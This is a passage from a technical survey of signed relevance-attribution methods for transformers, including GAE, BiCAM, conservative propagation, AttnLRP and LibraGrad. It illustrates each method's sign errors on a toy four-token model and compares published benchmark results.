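The obvious way to get negative scores is to delete the clamp, which is a single operation in GAE's formula. Each layer's matrix then becomes the average of ∇A ⊙ A over the heads, and the other rules stay the same. In the four-token model, this produces a negative score, but for the wrong token.

### Removing the clamp

Two attention steps carry the evidence against the caption. In layer 1, S takes N's −1, and attention times gradient is −0.5. In layer 2, [CLS] takes that value from S, and the product is again −0.5. The step from P to [CLS] has a product of +1.0. GAE multiplies the products along each route:

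P: 1.0, S: −0.5, N: (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25

N, the mismatching word, now appears to support the caption.

This error comes from the same double counting that made N's score too low when N held +1. The −0.5 in layer 1 already measures N's full effect on the final score, including the part that passes through S, and the −0.5 in layer 2 measures the same effect one step later. Multiplying the two gives a positive number, so N appears to support the final score when it actually lowers it.

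The sign of a token's score then depends on how many steps its route has. If N's value passed through one more token between S and [CLS], multiplying three factors of −0.5 would give −0.125, which has the right sign only because the number of factors is odd. For the logit "the caption does not fit", which is the negative of the first logit, P gets −1.0 and S gets +0.5, but N still gets +0.25, so it appears to support both answers.

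The problem is worse when a token collects from both positive and negative values. In the earlier five-token version, S collected from N, which held −4, and from a matching word M, which held 2. The true contributions were −1.0 for N and +0.5 for M. Without the clamp, the map assigns +0.5 to N and −0.25 to M, so both signs are wrong.

In a trained model the damage may be smaller. Multiplying out two layers gives

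(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁

and only the last term contains the sign error. Chefer and colleagues note that gradients are usually small, and the product of two small numbers is much smaller still. If the target score were a tenth as large, P would get 0.1, S −0.05 and N 0.0025. N's false support would be barely visible, and S would take nearly all the blame. But a 12-layer model has 66 ways to choose two layers for a two-step route, and each can pass through any token, so small terms can add up.

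### Reversing the target and keeping the clamp

A second pass on the negative of the score, with the clamp in place, gave 0 for P, 0.25 for N and 0.5 for S. This pass avoids the sign error because it keeps a route only if every step on it contributes negatively to the score. It therefore loses every route with steps of both signs.

Suppose M holds 4 and N holds −2. S collects half of each and becomes 1, so it now raises the score. The true contributions are +1.0 for P, +1.0 for M and −0.5 for N. In the reversed pass, the step from S to [CLS] is negative, so the clamp deletes both that step and N's route. Every token other than [CLS] gets zero, so the map shows no opposition to the caption. An opposing word can therefore disappear from both maps if it shares a carrier with a stronger supporting word.

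### Adding the layers instead of multiplying them

The third repair adds up the [CLS] rows of each layer's signed matrix instead of multiplying the matrices. In layer 1, [CLS] attends only to itself and holds the value 0, so its row adds nothing. Layer 2 adds +1.0 for P and −0.5 for S.

| Token | True contribution | GAE | Clamp removed | Target reversed, clamp kept | Signed layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
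| P (patch) | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| N (mismatching word) | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| S (separator) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last column adds up to 0.5, the whole score, so the amount of opposing evidence is right, but it is assigned to S, which carried the information, instead of N, where it came from. Adding up all the rows instead of only the [CLS] row would assign −0.5 to N, but S would also have −0.5, and the total would be 0.

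Ignoring the routes through other tokens may do little harm to the ranking. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) tested both kinds of sum on BERT by masking the top-ranked words and measuring the drop in confidence. On film reviews, the average drop was 0.236 for the [CLS] row, 0.115 for Grad-SAM, which adds up all the rows, and 0.178 for Shapley values estimated with SHAP. On news articles, the figures were 0.144, 0.086 and 0.163 respectively. Both sums had negative values clamped to zero, so these results don't show how keeping those values would affect the ranking.

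Liu and colleagues tested the sign of a one-layer version, attention times gradient in the last layer. On VisualBERT and LXMERT, it did worse on their violation test than GAE, which has no negative scores. In the LXMERT examples that failed, the tokens with the most negative scores often strongly supported the answer. The failure rate was 2% on restaurant reviews, with networks that have only one attention layer. These results fit the idea that positions deep in a transformer carry information from other tokens, although Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

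### Why most methods clamp

According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), Grad-SAM clamps the gradients so that negative ones don't cancel positive influence in the average. A signed contribution requires letting negative values cancel positive ones.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) measured how the clamp affects relevance maps for models that write text about images. Its method adds up gradient maps from different layers, giving more weight to heads that respond to the image. The maps were compared with object outlines in the PascalVOC photographs. For LLaVA, using only the last layer, the overlap (IoU) was 33.05 with the clamp and 24.54 without it. Using all layers, it was 36.34 with the clamp and 31.56 without it. The last-layer gain from the clamp was smaller for Florence-2 (2 points) and PaliGemma (0.65 points).

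This is good evidence that clamping helps outline objects, but the test gives no credit for a correct negative score. DEX-AR also puts signed maps at a disadvantage by rescaling each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the scores run from −1 to +1, a patch with no effect gets 0.5 and looks half relevant. Part of LLaVA's loss may come from this rescaling.

### The full gradient on real images

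Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why GAE and its successors use only positive gradients. They removed the clamp from GAE (the first repair above) and ran it on ViT-Base, drawing positive scores in red, negative scores in blue and zero in white.

In photographs of two different animals, the map for one animal was red on that animal and blue on the other. GAE's maps often gave the second animal some positive relevance and had noisier backgrounds. Earlier methods also gave both signs at once, although Cui and colleagues present theirs as the first to do so. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), for example, combined token features, their gradients and attention weights into scores that can be negative.

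In another test, maps made with the absolute value of the gradient could not tell classes apart. The four-token model shows why. With absolute values, P gets 1.0, S gets 0.5 and N gets 0.25 for both the score and its negative.

The full gradient failed on photographs of a single object. The map covered only part of the object and assigned some relevance to the background. Cui and colleagues explain this by asking where attention would go if one adjusted the model to lower the target logit. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, attention would move from one animal to the other. In a picture of only a snail, all 1,000 classes depend on the same region, so the other 999 classes together shift attention in a direction that is hard to interpret.

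To test the first half of this account, they adjusted only the model's attention weights to lower the "zebra" logit step by step. The positive relevance moved gradually from the zebra to the elephant. They did not run a comparable test for the account of single objects.

The sign error is another possible explanation. The patches of a single object exchange information over many layers, and the map shows any route with two negative steps as support. A second animal may be easier to map because its patches can count against the target in a single step from [CLS], where the sign is right. Both explanations could be true, but comparing the multiplied map with a plain sum of the same layers would help to separate them, because the maps differ only in the routes with several steps.

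Cui and colleagues' first remedy is to add a competing object. They place a picture of a zebra beside the photograph, and the map then covers the whole original object. For their main numerical test, they stitched a zebra picture to each of 5,000 ImageNet validation images, none of them of zebras, and used the original image's label as the target. When they masked the highest-scoring patches first, the full gradient and GAE performed about equally. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, the full gradient was clearly better on both ViT-Base and ViT-Large. Its scores led to the zebra being masked first, and recognition of the original object improved at the start. They plot the results as curves but don't report the areas under them.

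This shows that the most negative scores fell on something that competed with the label. The test is also the easiest case for the method, because the researchers put a large, separate competing region in every image. It doesn't show whether negative scores within an ordinary photograph are correct.

### Naming the rival in the target score

The second remedy changes the target score instead of the image. Cui and colleagues replace the logit of one class with a comparison of two, such as logit₁ − logit₂. In the snail example, the closest competing classes were "conch" and "slug", so the map then shows which parts of the image favour "snail" over each of them.

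The best example is a photograph labelled "kite" that the model classified as a bald eagle. The comparison map showed the bird's white head as evidence for "kite", which makes no sense for a kite. A search of the ImageNet training images found many bald eagles labelled "kite", which anyone can confirm without relying on the map.

They treat several formulas as interchangeable, including the one they mainly use, (logit₁ − logit₂)/logit₁, but the formulas are not equivalent. The plain difference, logit₁ − logit₂, is safer than the ratio. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the ratio but not the probabilities or the difference. Also, if logit₂ is zero, the gradient of the ratio with respect to logit₁ is zero.

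Contrastive targets predate these maps. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) used a contrastive version of LRP to produce different maps for "zebra" and "African elephant". Plain LRP had produced the same map for both.

With many classes, the choice of rival matters. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts either the mean of the other logits or their log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. For the latter, the target is

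y_t − log Σ exp(y_s), summed over all classes s other than t

which equals the log odds of class t. Its gradient is

∇y_t − Σ α_s ∇y_s

where α_s is class s's share of the probability that t does not have. The strongest rival therefore counts most. With the mean, each of 999 rivals counts for about a thousandth, and strong rivals have little influence.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) used the probability p_t itself as the target. Its gradient is the one above multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t), which is 0.25 when p_t is 0.5 but only about 0.015 when p_t is 0.985. This factor changes only the scale of the map if a method uses each gradient once. In a method that multiplies layers, it also shrinks long routes more than short ones, which is the opposite of what CLIP's learned constant does.

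One experiment produced contrastive maps for a vision transformer trained to recognise dishes, using gradient-weighted rollout without clamping negative values to zero. When the model had trouble deciding whether a plate was pad thai or rice, the contrastive map showed more detail than the ordinary one. For sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had about 5% probability each, the two maps looked alike. These results come from a few selected pictures.

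Eriksson and colleagues ran their test on a convolutional network that identifies birds. They kept the parts of each image with positive scores, blurred the rest, and measured the probability of the top class relative to the runner-up. Among images with a strong runner-up, this rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the ordinary map and to 0.858 with the contrastive one. Where one class dominated, it fell from 0.985 to 0.981 and 0.979, respectively. They suggest that the many weak alternatives largely cancel each other, which leaves little to subtract. They also point out that a map made from the gradient of a probability is expected to do well in a test that measures probability.

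A contrastive target can't correct the unclamped rule's sign error. In the four-token model, "fits" minus "does not fit" is twice the original score, so every gradient doubles. The value for the patch, P, rises to 2.0 and S falls to −1.0, but the value for the mismatching word, N, rises from +0.25 to +1.0. N now appears to give half as much support as P, up from a quarter.

A relevance map can lose its signs even when it is computed from the difference between two answers' logits. Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, study questions about where one object lies relative to another. They subtract the logit of the strongest rival answer from that of the target answer, multiply hidden states by their gradients, and take absolute values. The map therefore doesn't show whether a patch favours "right" over "left" or the reverse.

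### BiCAM

BiCAM, which *What Helps—and What Hurts* introduces, adds signed layers together. For patch j in one layer, it computes

Σₕ αⱼ (vⱼ · g)

where the sum runs over the heads, αⱼ is the attention from [CLS] to the patch, vⱼ is the patch's value vector, and g is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the head's output at [CLS]. The dot product vⱼ · g is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, so this is attention times gradient again. BiCAM adds the results over the last two thirds of the layers and never clamps them. In the four-token model, layer 2 gives P +1.0 and S −0.5, as in the third repair.

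BiCAM softens the attention weights by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 before softmax. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. Because these are not the weights the model used, the map's scores no longer add up to what attention contributed.

The table compares BiCAM with other maps on ViT-B/16, including AG-CAM, which also weights attention by gradients. The removal score is the area under the curve in the negative perturbation test minus the area in the positive one. For VOC and COCO, whose photographs often show several objects, the table gives the overlap of positive scores with the target object and of negative scores with the other objects.

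| Map | ImageNet IoU | VOC IoU | COCO IoU | ImageNet removal | VOC removal | COCO removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.133 | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.116 | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM, whole map | 0.542 | – | – | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |
| BiCAM, positive scores | – | 0.370 | 0.297 | – | – | – |
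| BiCAM, negative scores | – | 0.259 | 0.114 | – | – | – |

BiCAM has the best score in every column, usually by a small margin. The negative scores locate the other objects fairly well on VOC and poorly on COCO. It is hard to tell how good 0.259 is without a rival method or a chance-level score to compare it with.

The removal scores are weak evidence about the negative values. On VOC, BiCAM's area in the positive test was 0.469 and AG-CAM's was 0.501, where lower is better. In the negative test, which removes the most negative patches first, BiCAM's area was 0.931 and AG-CAM's was 0.928. Almost all of BiCAM's improvement came from the patches that supported the class, as expected from a test that measures accuracy.

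BiCAM leads in overlap on ImageNet because its maps cover more of the picture. It had a recall of 0.929 and a precision of 0.590, while AG-CAM had a recall of 0.628 and a precision of 0.830. The scoring rescales each map to a range of 0 to 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as part of the object. If the original scores run from −3 to +1, that cut-off corresponds to −1, so a patch with no effect, which scores 0, counts as part of the object.

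Still, BiCAM produces usable maps for single objects, where Cui and colleagues' multiplied version failed. This suggests that multiplication was part of their problem. The comparison isn't clean, because BiCAM also leaves out the first four of the 12 layers and softens the attention, and both choices matter a great deal on VOC:

| Layers added | Temperature | IoU, positive scores | Removal score |
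|---|---|---|---|
| Last 8 (chosen) | 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 2 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The chosen settings give the best outlines, but using all the layers or a temperature of 3 gives a better removal score. At a temperature of 1, which keeps the model's own attention weights, the overlap drops to 0.105. The settings were chosen on VOC, which is also one of the three test sets, so they suit part of the data on which BiCAM does well.

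Signed scores can also be summarized by dividing the total of the positive scores by the total of the negative ones. In the four-token model this ratio is 1.0/0.5 = 2, which is correct even though the negative score is assigned to S. Adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to change the model's answer, raised the ratio on VOC. The change in the ratio separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.84. As defined, however, the measure compares an attacked image with its clean original, which a defender would not normally have.

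*What Helps—and What Hurts* cautions that a patch's negative relevance describes the effect of a very small change, which can have the opposite sign from the effect of removing the patch. Suppose [CLS] attends equally to two patches with values 2 and 1, so the model's score is 1.5. The map gives the second patch +0.5, but if someone deletes that patch, softmax gives all the attention to the first and the score rises to 2. The +0.5 is still correct, because the second patch's value was adding to the original score.

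## Signed scores from propagation through the whole network

BiCAM gets the signs right within each layer, but in the four-token model it assigns N's contribution to S. GAE without its clamp traces the evidence back to N, but it gets the sign wrong because it multiplies one full contribution by another. A correct map needs a rule that passes S's −0.5 back to N unchanged.

Gradient × input looks like such a rule. For a real token, it multiplies each entry of the starting vector by that entry's gradient and adds up the products. Backpropagation carries the gradient through every part of the model, including the value vectors and feed-forward networks. With fixed attention, the method gives the true contributions in the four-token model. But on trained image-text transformers, it did no better than random scores on Liu and colleagues' test of the sign.

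### Where gradient × input loses the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the trouble to two parts of the network. They rewrote gradient × input as an LRP rule, in which each output yⱼ of a layer hands relevance to each input xᵢ:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ/yⱼ) × R(yⱼ)

They could then check, one component at a time, whether the relevance going in equals the relevance coming out.

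Layer normalisation fails badly. If Var is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

relevance below = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) × relevance above

With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, normalisation passes on only a millionth of the total. The sum of gradient × input measures the effect of increasing all the inputs by the same small percentage, and normalisation cancels that kind of change. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones offset each other almost completely, whatever the value of the logit.

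Gradient × input contributions don't add up to the target score in attention because the attention weights also depend on the tokens. Suppose that in layer 2 of the four-token model, [CLS] gives P an attention score equal to P's number, 2, and gives S an attention score equal to S's number plus 3, which is also 2. Softmax still gives each a weight of 0.5, and the target score is still 0.5. But N now both lowers the target score by making S negative and raises it by drawing attention away from S. Gradient × input gives P +2.5 and N +0.25, so the total is 2.75 instead of 0.5, and N, the mismatching word, appears to support the caption.

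The excess of 2.25 is the covariance between the values and the part of the attention scores that depends on the tokens. That part, which excludes the constant 3, is 2 for P and −1 for S. Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, the excess involves twice this covariance when the queries also depend on the tokens. Keys and values come from the same vectors, so the covariance will rarely be zero in a trained model.

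### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

The fix, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants during the backward pass. Every attention layer then acts as a linear layer whose weights are the attention values, and ordinary gradient × input gives the relevance scores. In code, this takes one stop-gradient call at each place. The forward pass doesn't change, and the backward pass takes slightly less compute.

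In the four-token model, the result matches that of the basic LRP rule:

P: +1.0, N: −0.5, S: 0, sum: 0.5

The sign survives because each step divides the amount it received, whereas GAE multiplies by a new amount at each step. The repair also separates tokens that share a carrier. In the five-token version, S held −1, the sum of −2 from N and +1 from the matching word M. The −0.5 that S adds at [CLS] therefore divides into −1.0 for N and +0.5 for M, which are the true contributions, whereas GAE gave both words zero.

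Ali and colleagues tested whether the scores add up to the model's output. For a handwritten-digit classifier, the sum for plain gradient × input almost moved in the opposite direction to the output. With the repair, the sum followed the output closely, apart from small gaps that probably come from bias terms, the constants that layers add regardless of the input.

They also tested the ranking by starting from an empty input and restoring the highest-scoring tokens first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. In the digit images, each token is a small region.

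| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate speech | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.358 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.942 |
| Attention held fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation held fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.947 |
| Both held fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.948 |

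Most of the improvement comes from fixing normalisation. Fixing attention alone helps little and slightly hurts on IMDB. Even without either fix, gradient × input beats GAE in all four columns, though a test of ranking can't show whether the signs of the relevance scores are right.

One application does use the signs. Ali and colleagues computed relevance scores for the difference between a sentiment classifier's positive and negative logits, then collected the scores of people's names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction towards positive, while "castro", "saddam hussein" and the family name "chan" pushed it towards negative. A map without negative numbers would have shown only half of this pattern for each logit.

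### AttnLRP, rule by rule

Methods that hold attention fixed give queries and keys no relevance, so a token that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere scores zero. AttnLRP, the LRP variant in several of the comparisons above, also propagates relevance through the attention weights, with a rule for each kind of operation.

Linear layers use the basic rule, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The bias receives a share of the relevance, as if it were another input. Activation functions such as GELU have one input and one output, so they pass relevance on unchanged.

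Image transformers need a different linear rule, because their gradients are noisy. It adds γ times the positive part of each contribution (when the neuron's total is positive):

share of input i = (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖ + γzₖ⁺)

Here zᵢ is the contribution of input i. For contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives shares of +3 and −1. With γ at 0.25 the shares are about +2.73 and −0.73, and with a very large γ they become +2 and 0, as under the positive-only rule. *AttnLRP* uses a γ of 0.25 in the layer that reads the patches and 0.05 in the feed-forward layers. The signs are preserved, but each of these layers slightly shrinks the opposing share.

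The product of attention weights and values is a sum of terms, each one weight times one value. The propagation rule gives each term its share of the relevance and splits that share equally between the term's two factors. This avoids the doubling of relevance that Transformer Attribution corrects with a separate normalisation step. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

Softmax takes a list of scores x and returns weights s. If the weights have relevance R, the scores get

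xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR)

The rest of the relevance goes to a hidden bias. Softmax has this bias because it returns equal, nonzero weights when all its inputs are zero. Earlier variants assigned all the relevance to the scores. When *AttnLRP* tested this approach on LLaMa 2, a language model, the relevance values reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 under its own rule, and the heatmap looked like random noise.

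Normalisation passes relevance on unchanged, much as conservative propagation does.

In the version of the four-token model where attention responds to the tokens, the two terms that reach [CLS] are +1.0 from P and −0.5 from S. The rules leave half of each term with the values, +0.5 and −0.25, and send the other half to the attention weights. The softmax rule turns those halves into +0.75 for P's score and −0.75 for S's. S's score of 2 is the sum of −1 from its number and +3 from a constant, so the number receives +0.375 and the constant −1.125. After another equal split between query and key, the keys add about +0.38 to P and +0.19 to S. All the relevance S receives passes on to N.

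| Token | Attention held fixed | Gradient × input | AttnLRP | Effect of setting the number to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (patch) | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.88 | +1.38 |
| N (mismatching word) | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| S (separator) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.34 |

The last column recomputes attention after each change. Setting N to 0 raises the score only from 0.50 to 0.54, because [CLS] then attends more to S and less to P. AttnLRP's score for N is close to this small effect, whereas holding attention fixed counts only N's effect through the values. AttnLRP's token scores don't sum to 0.5 because the constants and the softmax bias account for the remaining −0.31.

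### Tests against GAE

*AttnLRP* compares the methods by removing tokens or pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. The image model is ViT-B/16, tested on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. LLaMa 2 classifies film reviews and predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral, a larger language model, the score is the share of questions for which the highest-ranked token belongs to the correct answer in the passage.

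| Method | ViT-B/16 | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| The same with the γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP has the top score in every test, but the reasons differ between tests. On images, adding the γ rule raises the score of conservative propagation from 2.53 to 6.06, while propagating relevance through queries and keys adds almost nothing. The large gain over GAE therefore comes with a rule that weakens opposing evidence. On Wikipedia, the attention rules account for about half of the improvement over conservative propagation. The rest comes from applying the equal-split rule to LLaMa 2's feed-forward layers,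 which need it because they multiply two branches together. GAE does well in the question-answering test, and it ties with AttnLRP at 0.94 on Flan-T5, which has simpler feed-forward layers.

Mehri and colleagues, whose comparison favoured GAE on most large image models, found the opposite ranking on ViT-B too. When they removed the top-ranked parts of ImageNet pictures, GAE scored 58.2, AttnLRP 38.5 and conservative propagation 33.3 (higher is better). The two papers used different measures, and *AttnLRP* removed individual pixels, which disadvantages methods that give one score per patch. The setting of γ could also matter, since conservative propagation without γ was no better than GAE in the first comparison. Using AttnLRP on a new image model will probably require tuning γ, which the paper lists as a limitation.

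### Positions as inputs

The rules above give positional encoding no score of its own. Bakish and colleagues treat each input as a pair made up of a token and its position. If the model adds a position vector to the token's vector, the basic rule divides the relevance between them.

Many language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Half of the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation, and each layer has its own position score. This works only if queries and keys receive relevance, so it requires a method like AttnLRP.

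Bakish and colleagues tested the extension on LLaMA 3, fine-tuned text classifiers and the image model DeiT, and report better results than AttnLRP on both text and images. In some cases the position scores alone beat earlier methods. But their last step clamps every entry before adding up a token's scores, which discards the signs carried through the network. Leaving out this clamp would give a signed map, but the published results are for the clamped version.

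### LibraGrad

LibraGrad, Mehri and colleagues' own method, builds on the fact that gradient × input scores for a classical network add up to its output once the biases get their shares too. They prove that multiplying two functions with this property makes the scores add up to twice the output, and that dividing one by the other makes them add up to zero. Transformers multiply and divide in many places. LibraGrad therefore stops the gradient through attention weights, normalisation divisors and the gates in activation functions, and halves it where a feed-forward network multiplies two branches.

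The doubling also affects CLIP, whose similarity score multiplies an image vector by a text vector. If the other steps are repaired and biases are ignored, gradient × input assigns the full score to the patches and again to the words, so the two maps sum to twice the score. Halving both maps would make them sum to the score.

The next table shows how the corrected gradients affect the results of four methods, averaged over the same six large image models. FullGrad+ adds up gradient × input at every layer, including the biases.

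| Method | Ordinary gradients | Balanced gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 29.1 | 44.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.1 | 62.6 |
| AttCAT | 43.0 | 61.2 |
| GAE | 48.7 | 51.5 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that methods combining attention with gradients, such as GAE and AttCAT, are unnecessary once gradients are balanced. The results support this for GAE, but AttCAT performs about as well as FullGrad+ and scored slightly higher with ViT-B on ImageNet (63.5 against 63.1).

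FullGrad+ has a flaw that the removal test doesn't detect. In the four-token model, it adds the scores at the input (+1.0 for P, −0.5 for N) to those after layer 1 (+1.0 for P, −0.5 for S). P gets +2.0, and N and S get −0.5 each. The total is twice the target score, and the separator again receives part of the negative score. Balanced gradient × input gives the right answer here, but it scores 18 points lower on the real models. Summing scores across layers may average out noise, which the small model doesn't have.

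In an ablation on EVA2-S, the correction for normalisation mattered most, as Ali and colleagues also found. Removing it lowered FullGrad+'s score from 71.7 to 49.9. Removing the correction for attention lowered the score to 65.2, and removing the one for activation functions lowered it only to 71.6. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of conservative propagation left out the activation functions, and the ablation suggests that this omission probably made little difference.

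### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP to look for a cause. Text tokens had most of the relevance, and the rest was spread thinly over the image. Both patterns tended to be strongest when the model was wrong.

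Before the model generates each word, a method called LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method of that name) computes the relevance of all the input tokens and adjusts the keys and values in every layer to give the image tokens a larger share. A penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the original ones, and LIME discards the adjustments after each word. The method needs no training data and doesn't change the model's weights, but each adjustment requires differentiating through the relevance calculation.

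On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best of five other methods that need no training reached 87.0%. In a captioning test, the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned 72% of the objects that were present, down from 75.2%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with a nonexistent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, while the share of present objects mentioned rose from 55.1% to 56.5%.

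Allouche and Keshet therefore provide good evidence that relevance is useful for steering a model, but weaker evidence about the signs of the scores. LIME raises the relevance of every image token, including a patch whose negative score correctly counted against a word, so it could work simply by giving the image more influence.

### When the signs disagree

In the table for the four-token model with responsive attention, N's score was −0.5, +0.25 or −0.06, depending on the rule. All three scores are calculated correctly, but the rules differ in whether N gets credit for moving attention, and how much.

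The same rule can give different answers for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies AttnLRP's equal split to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, the numbers get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both lists add up to 24, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one. The paper also compares two small networks that have identical weights and outputs but multiply queries, keys and values in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. These networks had no softmax, which fixes the order in a standard transformer, so the result shows a problem in principle more than it measures the error in real models.

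They also compared maps with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, and measured agreement as the average correlation within each text.

| Method | SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Propagating relevance through the softmax made agreement worse on SST, mainly because of the middle and later layers, and made no real difference on IMDB. In the four-token model, by contrast, AttnLRP was closer to the effect of removal. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule, which relies on small changes, misses the large shift in attention when a token is removed. Their correlations may also be too low because they first scaled each map to sum to 1, which reverses all the signs in a map with a negative total.

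*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also supports holding attention fixed for images. On ViT-B/16, sending the full gradient through attention lowered the object-localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. This score measures how well a map outlines the object, not whether its signs are correct. Still, fixed attention is a reasonable default for image classifiers, given this result and the small gain from queries and keys in the AttnLRP tests. The evidence for language models is divided.

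As with BiCAM, a negative score under any of these rules doesn't mean that deleting the token would raise the target score. Suppose attention in the four-token model responded twice as strongly to the numbers, with the constants adjusted so that the weights are still 0.5 and 0.5. Setting N to 0 would then lower the target score from 0.50 to 0.24, because [CLS]'s attention would shift sharply from P to S. N's score with attention held fixed would still be −0.5. That score correctly describes what N's value added on this forward pass, but N also kept [CLS]'s attention on P, and that effect is larger.

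### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on the question, then on how much of the model the user can reach.

| Method | Question | Access | Computation per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | Which tokens supported this output? | Attention weights and their gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Contrastive map | What favoured this answer over a particular rival? | Same as the method that makes the map | Same as that method |
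| Signed LRP | Which tokens pushed the score up or down on this forward pass? | All layers, with a modified backward pass | One forward and one backward pass |
| Shapley values | How does the score change as tokens appear and disappear? | Scores only | From 81 forward passes for 40 tokens to several thousand |

GAE is enough for quickly seeing which parts of the input support an answer, for instance to check that a classifier isn't relying on a watermark. It is a poor choice for explaining a wrong or uncertain answer, where the evidence against the answer matters most.

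A contrastive map changes only the target score, so it can be combined with the other methods, and it works best with signed LRP. When the target is the difference between two logits, the LRP scores add up to that difference (apart from the biases), and each score's sign shows which answer the token supports. A GAE map of the same difference still clamps negative values to zero.

Signed LRP takes about as much computing time as GAE but more work to set up. Conservative propagation needs only a few lines of code in a standard transformer. Models that multiply branches in their feed-forward layers also need the halving rule, because without it the sum of the scores can be far from the model's output. In the LibraGrad tests on EVA2-S, which has such layers, the sum from conservative propagation differed from the output by 1,233 on average, compared with 2.2 for AttnLRP. LXT, an open-source library,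 implements AttnLRP for LLaMA and many other models. For architectures without ready-made rules, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that automatic differentiation already records.

LRP can need more memory than is available. Recomputing parts of the forward pass requires a second forward pass but reduces the memory needed. Even so, *AttnLRP* could not explain a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens on four 40 GB graphics cards, while methods that only alter the input and rerun the model could.

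Shapley values are the usual choice when the model is behind an interface that returns only probabilities. They also suit questions about dependence, such as whether the model would give the same answer without the picture. They are not necessarily more accurate than other methods. On ViT-B/16, Shapley values estimated with 2,000 runs per image scored 4.71 in the removal test, above GAE's 2.60 but below AttnLRP's 6.19.

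The check that takes the least compute for a single word or patch, such as the changed word in a foil, combines signed LRP with one more forward pass in which the token is masked or replaced by the correct word. Signed LRP shows what the token contributed on the actual input, and the extra pass shows how the output changes without it. If the two disagree in sign, the token probably acts through attention or together with other tokens, and a sensible next step is to mask it along with its neighbours.
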